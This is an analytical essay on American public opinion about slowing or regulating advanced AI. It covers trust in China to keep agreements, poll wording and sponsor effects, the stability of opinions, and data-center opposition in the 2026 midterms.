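The groups that care most about leading tend to be less cautious about AI. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. The figure was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30, and 50% among men and 36% among women. In the December Fox News poll, Balara found that Republicans, older voters and men were also more likely to favour rapid development, although majorities of every group chose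 caution. This pattern is consistent with the idea that wanting to lead makes people less cautious, but doesn't prove it.

Americans rate competing with China as less important than some other goals for AI. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, slightly under half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control. One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, told the Los Angeles Times that she didn't see why China's actions should oblige America to act the same way. Competition is still one of the better arguments for AI. When Fox News asked voters whether AI helps or hurts in several areas, American competitiveness was the only one where more said it helps (38%) than hurts (32%).

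Industry polling puts more emphasis on the rivalry. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, an association of technology companies, reports that 69% of voters would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the race on AI. That figure is plausible and close to RAND's result. But concern about China winning could lead someone to support either faster American development or an agreement that limits both countries.

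Many Americans also doubt that their country is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, while 18% called them about equal and 33% weren't sure. In a Gallup survey reported in Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025), only 15% were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years.

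This matters because a country with a large lead can slow down first and still be ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that it may be easiest for the United States to begin with a halt at home, but that a pause would have to include China if the American lead were small or non-existent. People who think China is already ahead might be especially reluctant for the United States to slow down alone, or they might think it has less to lose because it isn't winning. Pew's published results don't show which reaction is more common.

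### Would China keep an agreement?

The most direct evidence on trust comes from a politically sponsored survey, America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). McLaughlin & Associates, a Republican polling firm, ran it with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich. They questioned 2,000 registered voters online between 11 and 14 May 2024.

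The survey asked how much trust voters had "in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements" that limit AI development. The answers were:

- no trust: 74%
- somewhat trust: 14%
- a great deal of trust: 4%
- don't know: 9%

Distrust was high in both parties, at 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats.

The question's wording probably raised the 74% figure. Naming the Communist Party instead of China makes people think of the regime at its least appealing. The scale also offered no option such as "not much trust", so people with serious doubts had to choose between "somewhat trust" and "no trust". Some of the 74% may have thought compliance unlikely but possible. With the illustrative payoffs, though, even a 50% chance of compliance would be too low to justify slowing.

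Voters were also asked twice whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limit its development. The first time, 66% chose limits and 19% chose speed. They then read that slowing AI in the United States could make China and its Communist Party the world leader. Asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43% chose Chinese leadership and 36% chose rapid development at home. They next answered the question about trust. Asked again about limits and speed, 50% chose limits and 33% chose speed.

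The change differed enormously by generation:

| | No trust in China to comply | Want limits, first answer | Want limits, second answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby boomers and older | 89% | 73% | 52% | −21 |
| Generation X | 83% | 65% | 46% | −19 |
| Millennials | 65% | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| Generation Z | 30% | 55% | 53% | −2 |
| All voters | 74% | 66% | 50% | −16 |

The more a generation distrusted China, the more its support for limits fell after the questions about China. The two-country example predicts this, because people who expect the other country to cheat should be the ones who turn against slowing once they consider what that country would do. The oldest voters were the most cautious by a wide margin before those questions, but afterwards the four generations were within 7 points of each other.

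However, there are only four groups, and older voters were also more likely to consider Chinese leadership the greater risk (49% of baby boomers and older voters, compared with 23% of Generation Z). They may have changed their answers because they feared Chinese power, whether or not they thought China would keep a promise. Distrust also explains the party figures less well. Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to have no trust, but their support for limits fell by almost the same amount (16 points, compared with 14 for Democrats).

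The survey also had no comparison group. Everyone answered the questions about China, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their answers anyway when asked the same question again. Some may have guessed what the sponsor wanted. The text about China also gave only one side of the argument and didn't mention the possible risks of a race.

Even so, the result is some evidence against the claim that Americans will support limits only if China accepts them too. Since 74% had no trust in China to keep an agreement and 50% wanted limits on American AI at the end, at least 24% of all voters must have held both views. Some of them may have been thinking of rules on privacy or fake videos, which make sense whatever China does. Others may have thought that racing was too dangerous in any case. America's New Majority Project concludes only that the threat from China "can soften support"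 for restrictions, and adds that rapid development remains a minority position.

Beijing also has to be able to enforce a promise at home, and most Americans seem to think it could. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, asked 1,000 people in May 2026 which of two views was closer to theirs. 70% said the Communist Party controls both China's private companies and its military, and 30% said the companies are separate from the military. The question was about trade, but the answers imply that few Americans would expect Chinese companies to continue a project their government had agreed to stop. They are more likely to doubt that the government would want to stop the companies.

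Poushter, Fagan and Corichi found in *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) that many people abroad share Americans' distrust of China to regulate AI well, and that many distrust the United States too. Regulating AI well isn't the same as keeping an agreement, but Germans or Brazilians asked about a joint slowdown might doubt both China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to it.

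People also disagree about whether China is racing at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China's public statements and actions don't obviously suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. It adds that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship some advanced chips to China under certain conditions. But if the belief that there is a race spreads, China may feel compelled to join one. In the two-country example, this belief would make itself true. Each country would put the chance that the other complies below two-thirds, so both would race, and each would then have evidence that it was right.

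### Treaties, joint pauses and inspections

Inspections could make a slowdown worthwhile even for people who don't trust the other side. They raise the chance of compliance, because a country that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to cheat. They also make misplaced trust less costly, because a country that learns early that its rival is racing can start again before it falls far behind. Suppose that early warning raises the value of slowing alone from 0 to 1 in the first table. Slowing then pays if

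$$4p + (1-p) > 3p + 2(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The best American evidence on a treaty with inspections comes from a University of Maryland survey in summer 2025, in which 74% favoured banning lethal autonomous weapons. The university's centre for security studies notes that the White House had recently released an AI plan opposing regulation on the grounds that it would hold back American dominance (CISSM, 2025).

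The survey described only one version of the treaty, so we can't tell how much the inspections contributed to support. Respondents also weren't told whether China would sign. Some of the 74% may have assumed that it would, since the word "treaty" suggests that the important countries have joined.

There is less evidence on a joint slowdown of advanced AI, and it is less favourable. Fathom's survey found Americans almost evenly split on the idea. This is surprising if people mainly fear slowing down alone, because coordination should reassure them. Perhaps many doubted that it would work, and others may have objected to coordination itself. Gallup found that Americans favoured American progress in AI as well as safety rules and cooperation between countries, but respondents didn't have to say what they would do if these conflicted.

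Some survey questions implicitly include other countries' participation. Two of the three statements that Bullock and colleagues used to measure support for bans were about a "global ban". Such a ban would bind China by definition, so respondents could support it without having to trust China to join. The statements about slowing AI didn't mention other countries, yet average support for slowing was almost the same as for bans. The global wording may have attracted some people while the severity of a ban put others off, and the two effects can't be separated.

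None of these polls asked the same people, in otherwise identical words, about a pause by their own country alone and a pause that included its rivals. Comparing the two answers would show how much support depends on rivals pausing too. The polls also leave out Chinese opinion. The seven-country experiment included Chinese respondents, but it covered regulation in general, not a mutual slowdown with the United States.

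### What climate treaties suggest

Researchers have studied the same question more directly for climate change. *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve, 2013) reports a conjoint experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. People compared pairs of climate agreements that varied at random in features such as cost, the number of countries taking part and the penalty for missing targets. They were more likely to support agreements that cost less, covered more countries and imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets.

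The number of countries varied at random, so wider participation itself increased support. If opinion on AI works in the same way, an agreement that includes China should be more popular than one that doesn't, and some penalty for cheating should also increase support. But people who prefer a broad agreement may still be willing for their country to act alone. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found little enthusiasm for the idea that a country should cut its fossil fuel use only if others do. People were more willing to impose sanctions on countries that polluted. The American voters who wanted limits on AI despite not trusting China may have a similar attitude.

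AI differs from climate change in several ways, most of which make slowing alone look worse for AI. A country that cuts its emissions reduces the damage a little even if no other country does, but one that stops building superintelligence may achieve almost nothing if a rival builds it a year later. The rival could also gain a military advantage, whereas a country that keeps burning coal mainly gains cheaper energy. Compliance is also harder to check for AI, because a company can train a model in a building that looks like any other data center, while governments can estimate emissions from fuel statistics.

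A climate agreement needs dozens of countries, but a slowdown at the frontier of AI could begin with two. That may make an AI agreement easier to enforce, because there would be fewer countries to inspect and each would know whom to blame if the agreement failed.

No study seems to have randomly varied whether respondents were told the other side would comply with an agreement to slow AI. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment came closest, but respondents never learned whether China or the United States had agreed to the international rules, or whether anyone followed them. The 16-point fall in the 2024 poll is therefore the nearest thing to an estimate of how many American voters support limits only until they think about China. It could easily be too high, because the poll's text gave only one side of the argument, but it could also be too low, because voters weren't told that China had refused.

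## How firm are these opinions?

Support for limits on AI fell by 16 points within the 2024 poll on China, so it can't be completely settled. Most Americans seem firm in wanting some binding rules, but they are much less sure which rules they want and who should write them. Very few call AI the country's biggest problem.

### Eight ways of asking about oversight

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers an online survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute campaigns for AI safety. According to the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), its work includes educating policymakers and the public, so it has a stake in the answers. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways:

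| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
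| Support or oppose a formal review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Support or oppose federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

Oversight won on every question, but its support varied by 19 points, partly because the questions described different policies. The two most similar questions both asked about formal review, which got 68% when the alternative was a light touch and 65% on its own. That difference is smaller than the survey's margin of error of 4.2 points.

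The 78% partly reflects how extreme the alternative was. The "no regulation" option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which goes further than the industry's main campaigners ask for. Leading the Future, a pro-AI campaign funding network, wants one federal framework instead of separate state rules (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

Another of the institute's questions addresses that dispute more directly. Half of voters wanted states to be free to make AI rules until there is a federal law, 20% wanted states to keep that freedom permanently, and 16% wanted to take it away. The institute adds the 50% and the 20% and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. But adding the 50% and the 16% gives 66% who would accept an end to state regulation once Congress acts, which is closer to the industry's position.

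### Why support for a ban can triple

The institute also asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's that would last until research proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% chose it over mandatory standards.

People with firm opinions could also answer this way. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose a ban over no regulation, then reject it when the alternative is standards, without changing her mind.

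The result changes how we should read support for a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, almost the same as the 63% here. Many of those people might have preferred mandatory standards if the poll had included that option. However, the standards in the institute's question had to stop AI from evading human control. If no company could yet meet that requirement for its next model, the standards would amount to a pause.

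Among voters, 55% supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it. Support was lower than on any of the eight oversight questions.

### Do sponsors get the answers they want?

In 2023, the AI Policy Institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and says the results were close. This is somewhat reassuring about the institute's volunteer respondents, but it doesn't test whether the questions are fair, because the wording was the same.

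Comparing results from sponsors with different aims is more useful. According to Gold, Gallup, which doesn't campaign for AI safety, found in 2025 that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The institute's figures for support of oversight are no higher.

Sponsors on the other side also get similar answers when they ask similar questions. America's New Majority Project, which warned about Chinese AI, initially found that a large majority favored limiting AI development, as the AI Policy Institute had the year before. TechNet, an association of technology companies, found about as much concern about rivalry with China as RAND did. The AI Policy Institute also found that about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans wanted to keep AI from US adversaries.

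The clearest disagreement is between the institute's survey and Google's survey with Ipsos, but their questions set innovation against different things. In the institute's survey, 69% preferred a focus on safety review to a focus on AI's opportunities. In Google's, most people put AI innovation in science and medicine ahead of regulation to protect industries. The answers may differ because people can easily care more about safety than about protecting industries.

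So sponsors seem to influence the results mainly by deciding what to ask. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a few polls taken in different years, and sponsors may also withhold results they dislike.

### What 40 people can show

One researcher tried to change Americans' minds about international cooperation in two small randomised experiments, but neither significantly changed their attitudes. The results were posted on an online forum. In the first experiment, with 39 people, participants considered whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI, until most concluded that nobody should have it. In the second, 40 people imagined being the US president after an AI breakthrough and decided whether to order a pre-emptive military strike on China.

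This is weak evidence that those attitudes are firm, because such small experiments miss most realistic effects. Suppose that each experiment had two groups of $n = 20$ people, and that answers varied about as much as support for slowing AI did in the digital minds study, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.56 points on a seven-point scale. The smallest effect that the experiment would detect four times out of five is

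$$2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 2.8 \times 1.56 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{20}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

Participants already averaged 5.6 to 6.1 out of 7 on whether a joint international project would be better than a competitive race, so the average could have risen by at most 0.9 to 1.4 points. Answers probably varied less than I have assumed, since so many were near the top of the scale, but a moderate effect would still have been easy to miss. A researcher would need about 720 people in each group to detect a change of 0.23 points, the rough estimate given earlier for the effect of a message about AI's dangers.

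In the military scenario, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the strike, a gap that chance would rarely produce even with only ten people on each side. The two groups' attitudes to cooperation didn't differ clearly, but the small sample could have hidden a moderate difference.

The high starting scores don't show much commitment to a treaty either. Participants agreed most strongly that no country should have sole control of superintelligent AI, but few people would want one country to have sole control of anything important.

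### The same people four months later

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed Americans about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The two waves included mostly the same people, with 1,241, or 93% of the first group, taking part in both. This makes the comparison more precise than one between separate samples, where a change could come from recruiting different people.

| | February–March | June–July | Average change among people in both waves (95% range) |
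|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +3.4 points (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% | 39% | −1.4 points (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% | 61% | +12.5 points (+9.0 to +16.1) |

Opinion on regulation hardly moved, while opposition to local data centers rose sharply. Among Republicans, it went from 39% to 54%.

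An average can stay steady while many people change their minds in opposite directions, so the center correlated people's answers in the two waves. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answer didn't help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for data centers. These opinions are far from random, but quite a few people changed their answers.

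Some of that movement is probably careless answering. Even for a question about behaviour, how often people had used AI in the past month, the correlation between waves was only 0.66, although some people's use may have changed. The center published no correlation for the regulation question, so we don't know how many people changed their minds about it. The second wave ended on 19 July, too early to show whether opinions lasted through the AI news later that year.

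Over longer periods, opinion has moved towards caution. Dreksler and colleagues cite a survey in which American support for AI regulation rose from 57% in 2020 to 66% in 2022. They also report that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023.

They warn that measurement problems make such trends hard to establish. Few surveys use scientifically validated questions, which researchers have checked to make sure they measure what they are meant to. Surveys also ask about different periods, such as the next five years or a respondent's lifetime, so people may seem to have changed their minds when they were asked about a different period.

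### How much do people know?

In the summer wave, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 76% of Americans had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI. The other 24% had heard little or nothing, and 21% hadn't used AI in the past month.

People seem less sure about who should regulate AI than about whether anyone should. In the spring wave, 33% weren't sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, but only 1% weren't sure whether the government had done too little or too much. Part of this gap may come from how the survey presented the "not sure" option. Still, people who hadn't used AI recently were more likely to be unsure who should lead (42%) than frequent users were (28%), which suggests that unfamiliarity plays a part.

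Thirty percent of people also weren't sure how AI would affect US competition with China over the next ten years, the highest share for any of the 13 areas in the two waves. They might easily change their minds about a slowdown if a politician or pollster told them what China would do.

People may still have no opinion on international governance after reading arguments about it. In the July 2023 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 41% of US voters preferred international regulation and 24% preferred national regulation after reading arguments for both, so about a third preferred neither. Similarly, the most common choice of institution in RAND's survey was "none of the above".

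There seems to be almost no evidence on whether respondents know what existing international bodies do. Someone who picks "an international organisation" may be imagining inspectors with legal powers or a forum where diplomats talk. In another survey in the same review, 58% of UK adults doubted that countries could work together effectively on AI safety, so people who support international rules may expect little from them.

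### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

How important AI appears to voters depends heavily on whether they have to choose between issues. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters called AI the biggest issue facing the country and another 3% put it second. In July, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss. AI fell short of the 4% needed to appear in the published list.

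Far more people call AI important when they rate each issue separately. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote (54% of those backing Democrats and 34% of those backing Republicans). AI still ranked 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84%. In Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 81% of voters said it was essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But voters give up nothing by wanting a plan, and some may have cared only about the jobs.

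### Did AI change votes in November 2026?

AI probably affected some votes in the midterms, mainly through data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But voters could name many major factors. In the CBS News (2026) exit poll, about nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and a similar share said this about the cost of living.

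The local ballot measures are clearer evidence, because people voted on data centers directly. Voters passed 40 of the 41 measures to restrict them, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, though counts differed slightly between trackers. More than half of the measures were in Ohio. Places that hold such votes probably have unusually strong opposition, so the results can't represent the whole country.

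It is harder to tell whether the issue helped Democrats win. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports survey findings from August that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic than other people of the same party, ideology and demographic background. But people who disliked President Trump may also have turned against data centers because he defended them.

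Two other findings suggest a limited effect. Most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to run these ads.

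The election results of AI campaign groups don't settle how firm these opinions are. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports wins for 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First, a pro-regulation funding group (not the London pollster of the same name). Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many of them were in safe seats.

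People who vote against a data center also don't necessarily want to slow AI. When The Conversation's researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that AI itself may matter more than those explanations imply. Support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a center whose AI systems had to follow rules on safety, security, transparency and jobs. None of those rules dealt with water, noise or electricity prices. Either many opponents were worried about how the data centers would be used, or the promise of "guardrails" reassured them and they didn't think much about what it covered.
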